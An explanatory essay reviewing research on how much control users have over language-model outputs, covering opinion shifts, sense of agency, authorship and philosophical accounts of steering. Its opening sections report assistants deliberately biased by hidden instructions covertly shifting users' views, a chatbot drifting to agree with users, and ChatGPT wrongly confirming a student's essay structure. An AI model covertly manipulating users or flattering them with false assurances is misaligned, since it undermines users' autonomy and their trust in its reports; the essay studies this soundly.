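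Several of the same researchers have since repeated the work on a larger scale, with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the two experiments, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who received suggestions in favour of it ended up nearly half a point closer to that position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Another group read the model's arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect. About 30% of the people who received suggestions never accepted one, but their attitudes shifted too.

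The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. This time the researchers had asked the 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's views changed. The attitudes of participants who were shown suggestions moved towards those suggestions, while the control group's attitudes did not change.

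Most participants again found the assistant reasonable and denied that it had influenced them. The researchers warned some participants about its bias before they started and told others immediately afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift.

The experiments weren't designed to show why this happens. People may bring their opinions into line with what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or have one side's arguments fresher in mind. The first two explanations work less well for people who accepted no suggestions, unless the suggestions affected what they wrote in their own words. The experiments also don't show how long the shift lasts. Because the researchers made the assistants biased on purpose, the results show what a company could do with a hidden instruction, but they don't measure the effect of an ordinary autocomplete tool.

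### Conversations and summaries

Assistants that answer questions can also change people's minds. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy with language models, and 44% said the conversation had changed their views. The changes came from discussing the particular issue, not just from thinking about it or talking to a model. These participants seem to have been more aware of being influenced than the autocomplete users, perhaps because a policy discussion is openly about opinions, while autocomplete is offered as help with typing.

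A language model can shift users' opinions without being instructed to. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports on spoken conversations in which some versions of the model were instructed to take a side and one was not. All of them shifted opinions compared with a control group, whose answers barely changed. A model can also influence users who haven't asked for an opinion. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated issues. Among those who saw an AI summary, attitudes, intended behaviour and policy support moved towards the summary's position. Attitudes moved further when the summary was at the top of the page.

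One experiment seems to contradict these. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, had 266 people consider a controversial topic on which a chatbot took the opposite view. On a five-point scale, people who debated the chatbot for at least ten minutes changed their position by an average of 0.87, and people who only read a fixed statement by the model changed by an average of 0.75. The difference wasn't statistically significant. But both groups had read the model's arguments, so the comparison shows that debate added little to reading and doesn't test whether the arguments had an effect. The measure also counts changes in either direction, including those of people who became more convinced of their original view.

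The chatbot moved 1.19 points, further than the people did, and usually towards the middle. A version that had information about the participant moved 1.48 points. Participants noticed that the gap had narrowed but underestimated how much. A chatbot's eventual agreement may therefore not be a second opinion, since much of it can come from the user's own messages.

The model's wording also influences the user's later prompts. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) examines real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and measures how much each side adopts the other's wording. Users adapt to the model less than the model adapts to them, but about as much as people adapt to each other in ordinary dialogue. Xie and colleagues' formula doesn't account for this, so if Anna picks up a phrase from one verse and uses it in her next request, the formula counts the phrase as hers.

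## Why people feel in control, and when they are wrong

If Anna borrows a phrase from one of the model's verses, she may soon remember it as her own. Most of the people who wrote with a biased assistant denied that it had influenced them. People can't directly observe what made them or a model write a phrase, so they go by cues, such as how quickly the result came and whether it was what they wanted. These cues are usually reliable when people move an arm or turn on a tap, but less reliable when they prompt a language model.

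Psychologists call the experience of causing things the sense of agency, and they distinguish two parts, which can conflict. The feeling of agency is the immediate, unreflective experience of having caused something. The judgement of agency is the considered belief people report when asked whether they caused it.

### Prediction and inference

According to the comparator model, the sense of agency comes from prediction. When someone reaches for a cup, the nervous system predicts what the movement will look and feel like, then checks this against what the senses report. Didion, Wolski and colleagues (2024), in *Who did it?*, describe three comparisons, which would apply to Anna like this:

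| Comparison | What it tells the person | Anna's version |
|---|---|---|
| Desired result and perceived result | Whether they reached the goal | Is the verse dry? |
| Predicted result and perceived result | Whether they caused it | Is this what I expected my request to produce? |
| Desired result and predicted result | Whether they can control the situation | Did I expect my request to work? |

The second comparison works well for arm movements because years of practice have made the predictions precise. Anna can predict that her verse will mention bees, but not its wording. Almost any verse about bees would match that prediction, so she can learn little from a match about how much of the verse she caused.

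Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley proposed in 1999 that the mind infers afterwards whether it caused an event, much as it infers any other cause. People feel that they caused an event when they thought of it beforehand (priority), the event fits the thought (consistency) and nothing else seems to explain it (exclusivity).

*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) describes a later experiment by Wegner and two colleagues. Each participant wore a smock and kept their arms at their sides while an experimenter standing behind them reached forward through the sleeves. Participants reported some control over the experimenter's arms, especially when they heard instructions announcing each movement in advance. The instructions gave them a thought that came before the movement and matched it.

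A chatbot nearly always meets the condition of priority, because the user types before it replies. With autocomplete, a suggestion may appear before the writer has decided what to say, and the writer may then believe it is what they were about to write.

Exclusivity is less straightforward. Users can't see the random draws, the weights or the system prompt, so these don't compete with the user as explanations for the text. The assistant does compete, since it writes in its own voice and calls itself "I". A user might therefore credit the assistant with something that came from the company's system prompt, or credit their own wording with something that came from a lucky random draw.

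Consistency is the condition most likely to mislead, because a reply can fit the user's wishes for reasons that have nothing to do with the prompt. How much a match should count as evidence depends on how likely it was anyway:

new odds = old odds × p(match | the wording helps) / p(match | the wording makes no difference)

Suppose Anna thinks it equally likely that asking for a dry verse makes 90% of verses dry, or that it makes no difference and 30% are dry regardless. If she gets a dry verse, the odds that her wording helps rise from even to 3 to 1. Suppose she also asks for rhyme, and birthday verses rhyme 95% of the time with that request and 90% without it. A rhyming verse multiplies the odds that this request helps by only 1.06. She got what she asked for both times, but the rhyme is almost no evidence that asking made a difference. To tell the cases apart, she would need to know what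 the model writes when she leaves the request out.

### The illusion of control

In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), the psychologist Ellen Langer showed that people can act as if they had control over pure chance. In one experiment, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their ticket and others were given one, which made no difference to their odds of winning. When someone later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen asked for an average of $8.67, and the others asked for $1.96.

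Langer proposed that people respond to features that normally go with skill, such as choice, competition, familiarity and personal involvement, even where skill is useless. The asking price is only an indirect measure of how much control people feel, though, because someone who picked their own ticket may want more for it after growing attached to it, or because they would hate to see it win for somebody else. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle mention a similar effect in gamblers, who place higher bets when they start the bet themselves.

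Prompting has many of the same features, since users choose their words and become familiar with the model through practice. Unlike in a lottery, some choices do work better than others, as the plastic-bottle experiment showed. The illusion is therefore likely to be about the effect of particular phrases.

A useless phrase can easily seem to work. Suppose Anna has a three in ten chance of getting a dry verse whatever she adds to her prompt, and she tries five different additions once each. There is an 83% chance that at least one will appear to work, the same as if she had sent one prompt five times. If she keeps using a phrase that appeared to work, her later successes will seem to confirm it, unless she also counts the failures and tries the request without it.

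### Giving a computer an instruction

Asking people whether they caused something gives only their judgement. To measure the feeling of having caused it, researchers often use temporal binding, the tendency to experience an action and its result as closer together in time than they were. Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported it in 2002. A participant might press a key, hear a tone 500 milliseconds later and estimate the gap as 400 milliseconds. If participants underestimate the gap more when they act voluntarily, researchers take the difference as a sign that they feel responsible for the tone.

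Earlier studies had used this measure on people who give orders to others. In one, a "leader" pressed a button and a "follower" responded by pressing a second button, which produced an outcome. Leaders showed binding for the follower's action, but neither person showed it for the outcome.

Didion, Garaialde and Coyle replaced the follower with a computer that did not use a language model. In their first experiment, participants pressed a key and heard a beep, then a synthetic voice named a direction and a square moved that way. The 35 participants analysed showed binding between the key press and the beep, but the delay between the voice and the movement seemed longer than it was. However, the beep came between the instruction and the computer's response, and participants had no reason to care where the square went.

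The second experiment removed the beep and added a game, in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose ten points. Participants chose the direction with an arrow key in one condition, and in the other they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. In both conditions, the voice answered "left" or "right" and the ghost moved that way. Among the 47 people analysed, binding appeared between the key press and the voice, with an average adjusted error of −42 milliseconds. The average error between the voice and the ghost's movement was +31 milliseconds, which was not significantly different from zero. Choosing the direction made no difference to either result.

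When people had used an arrow key and won points, they mostly judged that they had caused the movement, but when they had used the space bar, they mostly judged that they hadn't, whether they won or lost.

These judgements followed participants' actual control. One arrow key always moved the ghost left and the other never did, while with the space bar it moved left about half the time, whatever they did. Participants were asked to what extent they had caused the ghost "to move", which strictly speaking they also did with the space bar. They seem to have answered a more useful question, whether they had determined where it went.

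The binding results are harder to interpret. Before the analysis, the researchers adjusted each estimate for the length of the gap, because people tend to underestimate long gaps more than short ones. Errors adjusted in this way average out at about zero across the whole experiment, so if one gap comes out below zero, the other will tend to come out above it. The results are good evidence that the first gap felt shorter relative to the second. They are weaker evidence that people felt no agency at all over the ghost. (In the first experiment, the unadjusted errors showed a similar pattern.)

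Someone who asks a chatbot for a story also gives an instruction and waits for the computer to carry it out. By analogy, the user might have little immediate feeling of having made the story and still claim it on reflection, particularly after a detailed request. But the gaps in these experiments were under a second, whereas a story can take a minute to generate, which is too long to estimate sensibly in milliseconds. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle warn against assuming that the results apply to more meaningful tasks.

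Other research suggests that help from a computer can weaken people's sense of agency. In one experiment, a little assistance left participants' sense of agency intact, but a lot lowered it, even while helping them achieve their goals. If control means getting the result one aims at, those people may have had more control while feeling less of it.

### Clicking on generated images

Didion, Wolski and colleagues did use generative AI, though with clicks instead of prompts. In their online experiment, 28 people saw generated pictures of lions and human faces, each with a dot, usually on the nose, and one or two areas where they could click. After a delay of up to 0.7 seconds, a new picture appeared. The researchers had chosen the areas so that each click would have one of four kinds of result:

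- In realistic pictures, the head turned as expected.
- In changed pictures, the head turned but the subject also became something else, such as a fox in place of a lion.
- In distorted pictures, the face warped but remained recognisable.
- In abstract pictures, only shapes, colours and textures were left.

Participants estimated the delay and rated how strongly they felt that they had created the picture. Binding, measured from the delay estimates, was strongest for the abstract pictures, and significantly stronger than for the changed or distorted ones. But the ratings were lowest for the abstract pictures and highest for the realistic ones.

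The ratings fit Wegner and Wheatley's condition of consistency. They also make sense if people distinguish influence from control. The click set off the change every time, but it did just what the person would have expected only in the realistic pictures. The researchers also offer a less interesting explanation, that participants may simply have rated how much the new picture differed from the old one.

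It seems unlikely that people felt the most agency over the pictures they least felt they had created. The researchers suggest that attention or arousal may have shortened the apparent delay, since a lion that dissolves into orange fur is startling. They also found no difference in binding between the realistic and the changed pictures, and take this as a sign that a generator can add things nobody requested without disturbing the user's sense of agency. That seems too hopeful, because the experiment was small and people's ratings fell when the lion became a fox.

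### Whether binding measures agency

Researchers usually show binding by comparing the gap after a participant's key press with the gap between two events that the participant only observes. The key press involves movement as well as a feeling of agency, and movement alone can distort people's perception of time. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, tested whether this distortion explains the effect.

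The usual comparison came first. In one condition, participants pressed a key and a white symbol on the screen turned yellow after 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds. In the other, a symbol appeared and turned yellow by itself. Participants then held down the space bar for as long as they thought the gap had lasted. On average, they underestimated it by 149 milliseconds after a key press and by 79 milliseconds when they only watched, which is the standard pattern.

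In a second experiment with 40 new participants, both conditions included a key press. In one, the press turned a white symbol yellow. In the other, the symbol had already been changing colour at random, and the press triggered one last change that looked as if it would have happened anyway. People felt responsible for the change in the first condition but not in the second. Yet they underestimated the gap by about the same amount in both, 131 and 143 milliseconds respectively. An unplanned additional analysis favoured no difference over the expected difference by about seven to one.

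Desantis, Hughes and Waszak (2012), in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, had already found that binding was no stronger when people could predict exactly which tone their key press would produce. This is a problem for the comparator model, because if binding came from a match between prediction and result, a more precise prediction should have strengthened it. *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding* (2024) attributes the long dispute mainly to experiments in which other possible causes of the effect varied along with the action.

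One reply is that binding occurs between any cause and its effect, and that one's own actions are a special case. Gutzeit and colleagues accept that this would preserve a general link between binding and agency. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* provides some support for this reply. Participants judged a delay to be shorter when the experimenter caused the result than when the events were unrelated, and shorter still when they caused the result themselves. But they acted only in that last condition, so movement could explain the extra effect.

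The same problem affects the ghost game, where the first gap began with the participant's own key press and the second began with a voice. The difference between the gaps may reflect where people felt agency, or only that the first began with a movement. For now, people's own ratings are a safer guide to how much agency they felt, although pride and hindsight can distort those too.

Participants also clearly underestimated their influence over the colour-changing symbols. Their key press triggered the last change, but they gave themselves little credit because the symbol had been changing anyway. Similarly, a user who has seen a chatbot give a different answer each time might dismiss a real effect of the prompt as random variation.

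### Feeling that a text is one's own

Most research on writing with AI is about psychological ownership, the feeling that a piece of work is one's own. Ownership overlaps with agency, but people can feel they caused a text without feeling it is theirs.

In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024), 31 people produced stories of 150 to 200 words. Each wrote one story alone and used prompts of different lengths to have GPT-3.5 write three more. A program scored how similar in meaning each prompt was to its story, with identical texts scoring 1.

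| What participants wrote | Average length in words | Similarity to the story | Ownership (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A three-word prompt | 3 | 0.27 | 1.80 |
| A medium prompt | 67 | 0.43 | 3.90 |
| A prompt about as long as the story | 160 | 0.59 | 4.57 |
| The whole story | 171 | 1 | 6.29 |

Here people's sense of ownership roughly matched how much they had contributed. Longer prompts mostly contained more of the plot, so more of the story came from the participant. In a second experiment, with 34 other people, the benefit of longer prompts levelled off. Prompts of 200 to 250 words gave an average ownership score of 4.54, no higher than prompts of 150 to 200 words. Writing without the model gave an average score of 6.19.

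Longer prompts also take more effort, and effort may create a sense of ownership even when it adds nothing to the text. Joshi and Vogel tested a submit button that users had to hold down if their prompt was under 150 words. The wait could last up to 20 seconds in one version and 60 in another, and it shrank with every word. Prompts averaged about 75 words with either version, compared with 35 for an ordinary button. Many people either wrote a long prompt or wrote a short one and put up with the wait.

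In a follow-up, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel measured whether this made people feel that the stories were more their own. They also tried a slider that users had to move up and down to submit a short prompt. A 15-word prompt took 203 movements. Among 29 participants, the median ownership score was 28 out of 100 with an ordinary button, 41 with the hold-down button and 47.5 with the slider.

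People's sense of ownership was only weakly related to the length of the prompt or its similarity to the story, and more closely related to how mentally demanding they found the task. One participant felt "a slightly deeper connection" to the story after having to work for it with the slider. Moving the slider doesn't itself change the story, but it also led people to write longer prompts, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase in ownership came from effort alone. Participants also always used the ordinary button first, so practice may account for some of the increase.

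A second experiment added questions from a language model, such as how two characters had become friends. With the hold-down button or the slider, the median prompt grew to at least 150 words, about 100 more than without the questions. People's sense of ownership did not rise significantly. The researchers suggest that the effect of length had levelled off, or that people felt less attached to details the model had prompted them to add. With two groups of about 30 people, the comparison could easily have missed a modest increase.

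### Signing a text without feeling that one wrote it

People's public claims don't always match their feelings. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, asked 30 people to produce four postcards from New York and upload them to a website. They wrote one themselves, edited up to 30 words of a generated one, chose one from a set of three, and accepted one unchanged. They then rated whether each text belonged to them or to the AI and who had controlled its content.

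Participants felt much less ownership of all three generated postcards than of the one they had written, and their sense of ownership did not differ significantly among the three. They felt more in control when they could edit, but choosing among three texts did not make them feel more in control than getting just one. Despite feeling less ownership, 23 or 24 of the 30 left the AI out when they filled in the author's name for each generated postcard. Several participants described the AI as a tool, and one compared it to ghostwriters.

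The way the website asked for the name probably mattered a lot. In a second study with 96 people, participants selected authors from a list that included the AI, and 74% named it. Listing the AI may have reminded people of an option that hadn't occurred to them. The studies also differed in other ways, so the list may not explain the whole difference.

The second study provides evidence that people's feelings of ownership can change even when their contribution doesn't. Each participant got two ready-made postcards and was told that an AI had written one and a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written the other. Both came from the same stock of generated texts, with only the participant's chosen name added. People felt slightly more ownership when they thought an AI had written the text, but their ratings of control did not differ. In Wegner and Wheatley's terms, Sasha may have been a stronger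 rival explanation for the text than the AI was.

The first study had the opposite arrangement. Half of the participants got postcards from a model that the researchers had trained further on the participants' own writing, and the other half got standard postcards that they believed were personalised. The personalised texts were measurably closer to the participants' style, but this made no detectable difference to how much ownership or control they felt. With 15 people in each group, a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

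Feelings of agency and authorship can also differ in the opposite direction. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, Wang and Pushkarna (2026) studied a tool from Google DeepMind that shows how it has interpreted a request before it generates anything. If someone requests a picture of a cat's party, the tool might display a patio with a dashed border, marking it as the model's addition, and a question about which kind of cat the user wants. The user can change these details or click "You Decide".

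Eight people from the organisation tried the tool for half an hour. They rated their experience from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning the tool made no difference. The averages were 4.09 for agency, 3.89 for control, 3.22 for ownership and 2.75 for authorship, which the researchers define as willingness to claim public credit. One designer said the questions revealed assumptions they hadn't noticed. Another participant had chosen among options at every step and was no longer sure the result was what they had originally wanted.

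These numbers are only suggestive, because the study had eight participants, all colleagues, and no control group. The number for authorship is close to neutral, and opinions about authorship varied widely. One participant felt no ownership of any AI output because a logo in an earlier image had reminded them of the artists whose work went into the training data. That reason for refusing credit applies however well a person can steer the model. The postcard writers, by contrast, signed texts they felt little ownership of.

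### Blaming the prompt

When a reply is bad, people readily suspect the wording of the prompt because it is the possible cause they can most easily see and change. Exclusivity can therefore lead them to take too much blame for bad replies, as well as too much credit for good ones.

In the image-copying experiments, users who blamed their descriptions would often have been wrong, because the model had failed to follow a good description. Someone whose usual prompt stops working after the company edits the model's hidden instructions would also be wrong to blame the prompt.

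People don't always blame themselves, though. Didion, Wolski and colleagues cite an experiment by Tajima and colleagues in which either the user or a computer could drive a touch. Participants tended to credit themselves with correct outcomes and blame the system for incorrect ones. In that task, they could suspect the machine directly. People may have less reason to suspect a chatbot that answers fluently and apologises for misunderstanding, but the experiment didn't test this.

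People who wrongly blame the model for a bad response may give up on a request that a clearer prompt would fix. If they wrongly blame the prompt, they may spend an hour rewriting it when sending it again would have been enough, and then credit the last rewrite for a response that was good by chance.

### Feelings compared with causes

Some of the cues that raise people's sense of agency or ownership are better guides to control than others.

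| Cue | Effect on people's ratings | Relation to actual control |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a specific instruction | Raised judged agency in the ghost game | Good guide there, because the choice determined the direction |
| Getting an expected result | Raised judged agency over images | Unreliable when the result was likely anyway |
| Writing more of the content | Raised ownership of stories | Fair guide to contribution, but levels off |
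| Working harder to submit a prompt | Probably raised ownership | None, unless the work improves the prompt |
| Choosing among drafts | No detectable rise in felt control over postcards | Depends on how much the drafts differ |
| Seeing another possible cause | Lowered felt responsibility for a colour change | Can hide real influence |

People are most likely to overestimate their control when the model would have done what they wanted anyway, or when they change the prompt and then get a good output by chance. In the story about the old woman at the door, a user who thought the added sentence about the post had produced the word "letter" would have had all three of Wegner and Wheatley's cues and still been wrong three times out of four. People may also take too much credit for the improvement they get by revising a prompt, since blind rewriting achieved about half as much.

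People are more likely to underestimate their control when steering takes little effort. Choosing between pictures brought people closer to a goal image than rewriting the prompt did, but choosing a postcard felt no different from being given one. The postcards may have been too alike for the choice to matter, and nobody asked the people choosing pictures how much control they felt. Users may also overlook effects they didn't intend, such as a typo that changes an answer.

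These comparisons combine results from different experiments. Vafa and colleagues measured how close people came to a goal, while Draxler and colleagues measured how much control people felt. Joshi and Vogel came closest to measuring both, because they recorded ownership and how closely the story resembled the prompt. But a story can resemble the prompt without being what the writer wanted. None of these studies compared people's felt control over a language model with how reliably their prompts produced what they wanted.

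Such a study would be fairly simple. People would write down what they wanted before sending a prompt, then read one reply and estimate how often the same prompt would succeed. The researchers would run the prompt a hundred times and count the successes. They could also delete a phrase the user considered important and rerun the prompt with the same random numbers to see whether the phrase had mattered. Anna might turn out to have overestimated her control after one dry verse, and her brother to have underestimated his over the spelling check.

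## Where the agency lies: the main positions

People could agree on exactly how often Anna's prompt produces a dry verse and still disagree about whether she steered the model, the model steered itself, or nobody steered. They would be disagreeing about what counts as steering, and philosophers, critics and AI researchers have defended or suggested at least five answers.

### The model as a tool

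In the simplest account, the user acts and the model is the instrument. *The Prompt as Practice* (2026), an essay on the history of the word "prompt", reports a consensus that writing prompts amounts to programming in ordinary language, which it calls "programming in prose". Users borrow programming constructions, sometimes without knowing it. The instruction "For each paragraph in the essay, comment on the grammar" has the form of a loop. On this view, a vague prompt is like a badly written program, and the user is responsible for the output.

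A program carries out its instructions exactly, but *The Prompt as Practice* concedes that identical prompts can give different replies and that users have no direct control over what happens inside the model. In *On Vector Agency*, Arielli contrasts prompting with Photoshop's despeckle command, which smooths out image noise predictably. Someone who types "sunset" into an image generator has specified almost nothing about the picture.

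A defender can reply that a tool needn't be predictable in every detail. People paint with watercolour even though it runs, because they know roughly how it will run and can blot it when it goes wrong. Cao (2026) likewise draws on automation research in *What Makes Creation Human?* to argue that a highly automated process can remain under a high degree of human control. The reply works well for Anna's brother and his spelling check, but badly for the people who tried to copy a headline and, on average, got no closer by revising their instructions, because calling something a tool explains very little if the user can't correct what it does.

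### Commissioning and execution

Perhaps the user is more like a client who orders a work from someone else. The wax sculptor Daniel Druet made many of the figures that the artist Maurizio Cattelan used in installations between 1999 and 2006. Druet later claimed to be their author, and French courts dismissed the claim. As Arielli reads the case, the courts held that a work belongs to the person who conceives and frames it, even if someone else gives it physical form. Druet had made countless decisions about anatomy, expression and surface, but they had little effect on the idea behind the work. By analogy, the user supplies the conception and the model does what Druet did. (Copyright law treats a model differently from a human sculptor.)

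Arielli also notes that the analogy is limited, because a model may go further beyond its instructions than Druet did. A model that receives only a general instruction can introduce styles and scenes that the user never thought of, so it contributes to the conception as well as the execution.

Cao offers a way to save part of the analogy by distinguishing outsourcing execution from outsourcing judgement. Someone who can't paint may still know, from years of watching a family closely, exactly what a picture of them has to show. If a generator paints it, that person has outsourced only the execution. For Cao, control is lost when the judgement is outsourced too. A client who tells a sculptor to "make something nice", for example, has commissioned a statue but left the sculptor to conceive it. The commissioning view therefore fits some prompts and not others.

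### Selecting what the model simulates

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre. They develop an idea they credit to the writer Janus, calling the model, together with its random sampling and its interface, a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. The prompt makes some characters and situations more likely than others, and the model continues from there. For example, because fiction is full of love triangles, a conversation that starts to resemble one can lead a chatbot to play the rejected lover. Users can cause such a change "deliberately or unwittingly".

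Shanahan and colleagues' main illustration is the game of twenty questions. A person asked to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, but a model can just give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. Suppose there are 64 possible objects and each answer rules out half of those remaining. After four questions, four objects still fit every answer. If the player gives up, the model may name a teapot, and if the player regenerates that reply, it may name one of the other three. Shanahan and colleagues note that a model could avoid this by recording its object in hidden notes, and models that reason before they answer have room to do so.

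On this account, the user selects a range of possible texts by writing a prompt, and the model produces one of them. The character in the text may seem to have goals, but the model simulating it has no beliefs, preferences or agency of its own.

*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* argues that predicting text well is different from running a simulation. If a letter could have been written by a doctor or a patient, a good predictor spreads its probabilities over what either might write next, which isn't the same as simulating one of them. A system can also be very good at prediction and very bad at generating plausible text. Shanahan and colleagues partly answer this objection, because they already describe a spread of possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on. They also take no position on whether the model represents characters internally, and offer simulation as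 a way of describing its behaviour. That protects their account from the objection but makes it less of an explanation.

Their paper is mainly about base models. With an assistant model, the company has done most of the selecting before the user types anything.

### Agency spread across people and machines

Arielli rejects the search for a single place where the agency lies, and proposes "vector agency" instead. A vector is a quantity with a size and a direction, like a push. Everyone and everything that contributes to an output pushes it somewhere, some harder than others, and the output is the sum of the pushes:

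output = user + training data + designers + chance

When a user enters the prompt "a garden with people walking, in the style of Impressionism", what the model has learned from Monet makes the picture more likely to have water lilies and soft light. What it has learned from Degas makes figures in motion more likely too, but to a lesser degree. A more specific prompt gives the user more influence over the picture.

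Arielli sorts uses of image generators into five levels by how much the user contributes:

1. The user types a minimal prompt such as "sunset".
2. The user writes a detailed prompt.
3. The user generates many images and chooses among them.
4. The user edits the result, by hand or by having the model redo part of it.
5. The user changes technical settings, fixes the random seed or retrains the model.

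A higher level in the ranking doesn't guarantee more control. In the image-copying experiments, people got closer to their goal by choosing pictures than by rewriting prompts, which fits the ranking. But users who could set the seed did no better than those who couldn't.

If everything that makes a difference is an agent, then so are hammers, door handles and traffic lights. Arielli responds to this objection by arguing that a simple tool's apparent agency comes from the people who made it and use it. In Arielli's view, a trained model has more agency because it responds to new inputs in ways that nobody prescribed, but it still can't be an author, since authorship requires intention and accountability.

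A bigger problem is that adding the vectors assumes each push contributes its own share of the total, independently of the others. The causes of a generated text don't always have separate shares, as the switch from "man" to "letter" in the story about the old woman at the door showed. The vectors are a useful reminder of how many contributors there are, but they can't measure what each one contributed.

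People can also accept that influence runs in several directions and still consider the human to be in charge. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Distributed agency in AI-assisted L2 writing*, followed thirteen Taiwanese students through a year-long course in academic English. One student, May, had a vague interest in AI and game design. She asked ChatGPT for topics, liked one of its suggestions and had it set out both sides before committing to it, so the model had helped to form her intention. Another student, Esther, asked ChatGPT whether her introduction followed a standard structure. It said that it did and gave a supporting analysis, but her teacher later told her that the introduction didn't follow that structure.

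Chen and Liu hold that when a person works with a model, agency remains "human-initiated and -directed". But they take this view from earlier theories before examining the students' work, so it isn't a finding. The instructor also checked the chat logs to make sure nobody handed in generated text. The study therefore shows a model shaping the plans of students who had to do their own writing. It leaves open who directs the work when the user does much less.

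### The argument from probability

The most radical position is that no one controls the text, because the model computes probabilities and a random draw that no one controls then picks each token. Shanahan and colleagues come close to this when they deny the simulator any agency, although they think users can influence what it plays. There are also precedents in art. Arielli recalls Tristan Tzara's instructions for making a poem by pulling words from a hat, and John Cage's use of coin flips to compose music. Tzara and Cage wanted to give up control, whereas users of a language model might seem to lose it even if they want to keep it.

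The argument fails at its last step, because someone can control an outcome without controlling everything that contributes to it. A darts player can't control the small tremors in her arm. Suppose her darts scatter around the point she aims at, with a standard deviation σ of 2 cm both across and up and down. If the scatter follows the usual bell curve, the chance that a dart lands within a distance r of that point is

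p = 1 − exp( −r² / 2σ² )

That comes to 96% for a target with a radius of 5 cm and 12% for one with a radius of 1 cm. The throw is equally random in both cases, but she has good control over hitting the large target and poor control over hitting the small one. Similarly, the model picks every token of a corrected text by a random draw, and Anna's brother still gets correct spelling almost every time. He would have very little control over getting one particular wording of a birthday verse.

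Tzara could choose which words went into the hat, but unlike a user writing a prompt, he could not make one order more likely than another.

Removing the randomness doesn't help the argument either. If the program always picked the most likely token, Anna's prompt would give the same verse every time, apart from small computing differences between runs. If that verse ended on "golden years", her chance of getting the dry verse she wanted would fall from three in ten to zero, and resending the prompt wouldn't help.

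A better argument for "nobody steers" would rest on what users can foresee and correct. Someone who can't predict even the kind of text they will get, and can't change it when it is wrong, lacks control whether or not the program picks words at random. Control doesn't require foreseeing the exact words, since people seldom foresee the exact words of their own sentences. Users have more trouble with correction, as the copying experiments showed. The argument therefore has some force when the model doesn't respond to the user's corrections, but very little when the user only wants a spelling check.

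Companies train their assistants to make some kinds of reply likely, and they write system prompts for the same purpose. A company may therefore have a good deal of control over the tone of a text even when the user has none, so it is too strong to say that nobody controls it.

Another version of the argument appeals to mechanism instead of chance. On this version, nothing in the process really acts because the model only computes. A similar argument would show that people never act either, because their neurons only fire. Some philosophers accept that conclusion. Compatibilists reject it because they think people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary physical causes. They then have to explain which kinds of causes amount to control, and those explanations can be applied to prompting.

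### Three tests of control

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter first published in 1998, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) give an influential account of control, which they call guidance control. Roughly, people have guidance control of an action when it comes from their "own, weakly reasons-responsive mechanism". The mechanism is whatever process leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. It is weakly responsive if, in at least some cases, a good reason to act differently would have led the same process to a different action. In the fuller version, the process must also recognise reasons in a regular pattern.

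A person can have guidance control over an outcome even if the outcome could not have been different. A learner driver who decides to turn right guides the car, even if the instructor would otherwise have used the second set of controls to force a right turn.

In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the problem is a machine that operates between the person and the result. They were writing about weapons that select their own targets. Keeping a human "in the loop" isn't enough, they argue, if that human just presses a button whenever a light comes on. They build on guidance control and set two necessary conditions:

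- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. *Meaningful human control* (2021) adds that this person must have a proper moral and technical understanding of the system.

The third test comes from *Intention* (1957), in which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe it. Someone sawing a plank can say so without looking. If they don't know the plank is Smith's, they aren't intentionally sawing Smith's plank. Anscombe called this practical knowledge, and illustrated it with a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match the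 basket, the record is wrong, but if the man's own list doesn't match, he has made a mistake in what he bought.

Donald Davidson replied to this view with the example of a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. The man doesn't know whether the tenth copy is legible, but if it is, he made it intentionally. Similarly, the darts player doesn't know that she is hitting the target until the dart lands. Practical knowledge may therefore be too strict a general test of control, but it is still good for separating what people do from what they find out afterwards.

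### A poem about a grandmother

Marta's grandmother drove a night bus, disliked fuss and never baked. When Marta types "Write a poem about my grandmother", the model writes about flour on the grandmother's hands, stories by the fire and a love that lives on.

On another occasion, Marta writes a page describing the bus, the pencil behind her grandmother's ear and the hymns her grandmother sang with the wrong words. In the first draft, grateful passengers thank the driver, and Marta has the model remove them because her grandmother hated being thanked. The next draft compares the empty bus to a lit aquarium. Marta hadn't thought of that, but it fits the solitude her grandmother enjoyed, so she keeps it and asks for a new ending built around it.

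| Test | One line | A page and several revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance control | Clear for the request, doubtful for the poem | Much stronger for the poem, if the revisions work |
| Tracking | Fails for Marta's reasons beyond the subject | Largely met |
| Tracing | Met if she understands and endorses the poem | Met |
| Practical knowledge | She knows she is asking for a poem, and learns its contents by reading | She knows what the poem is about and why she changed it, and still learns most lines by reading |

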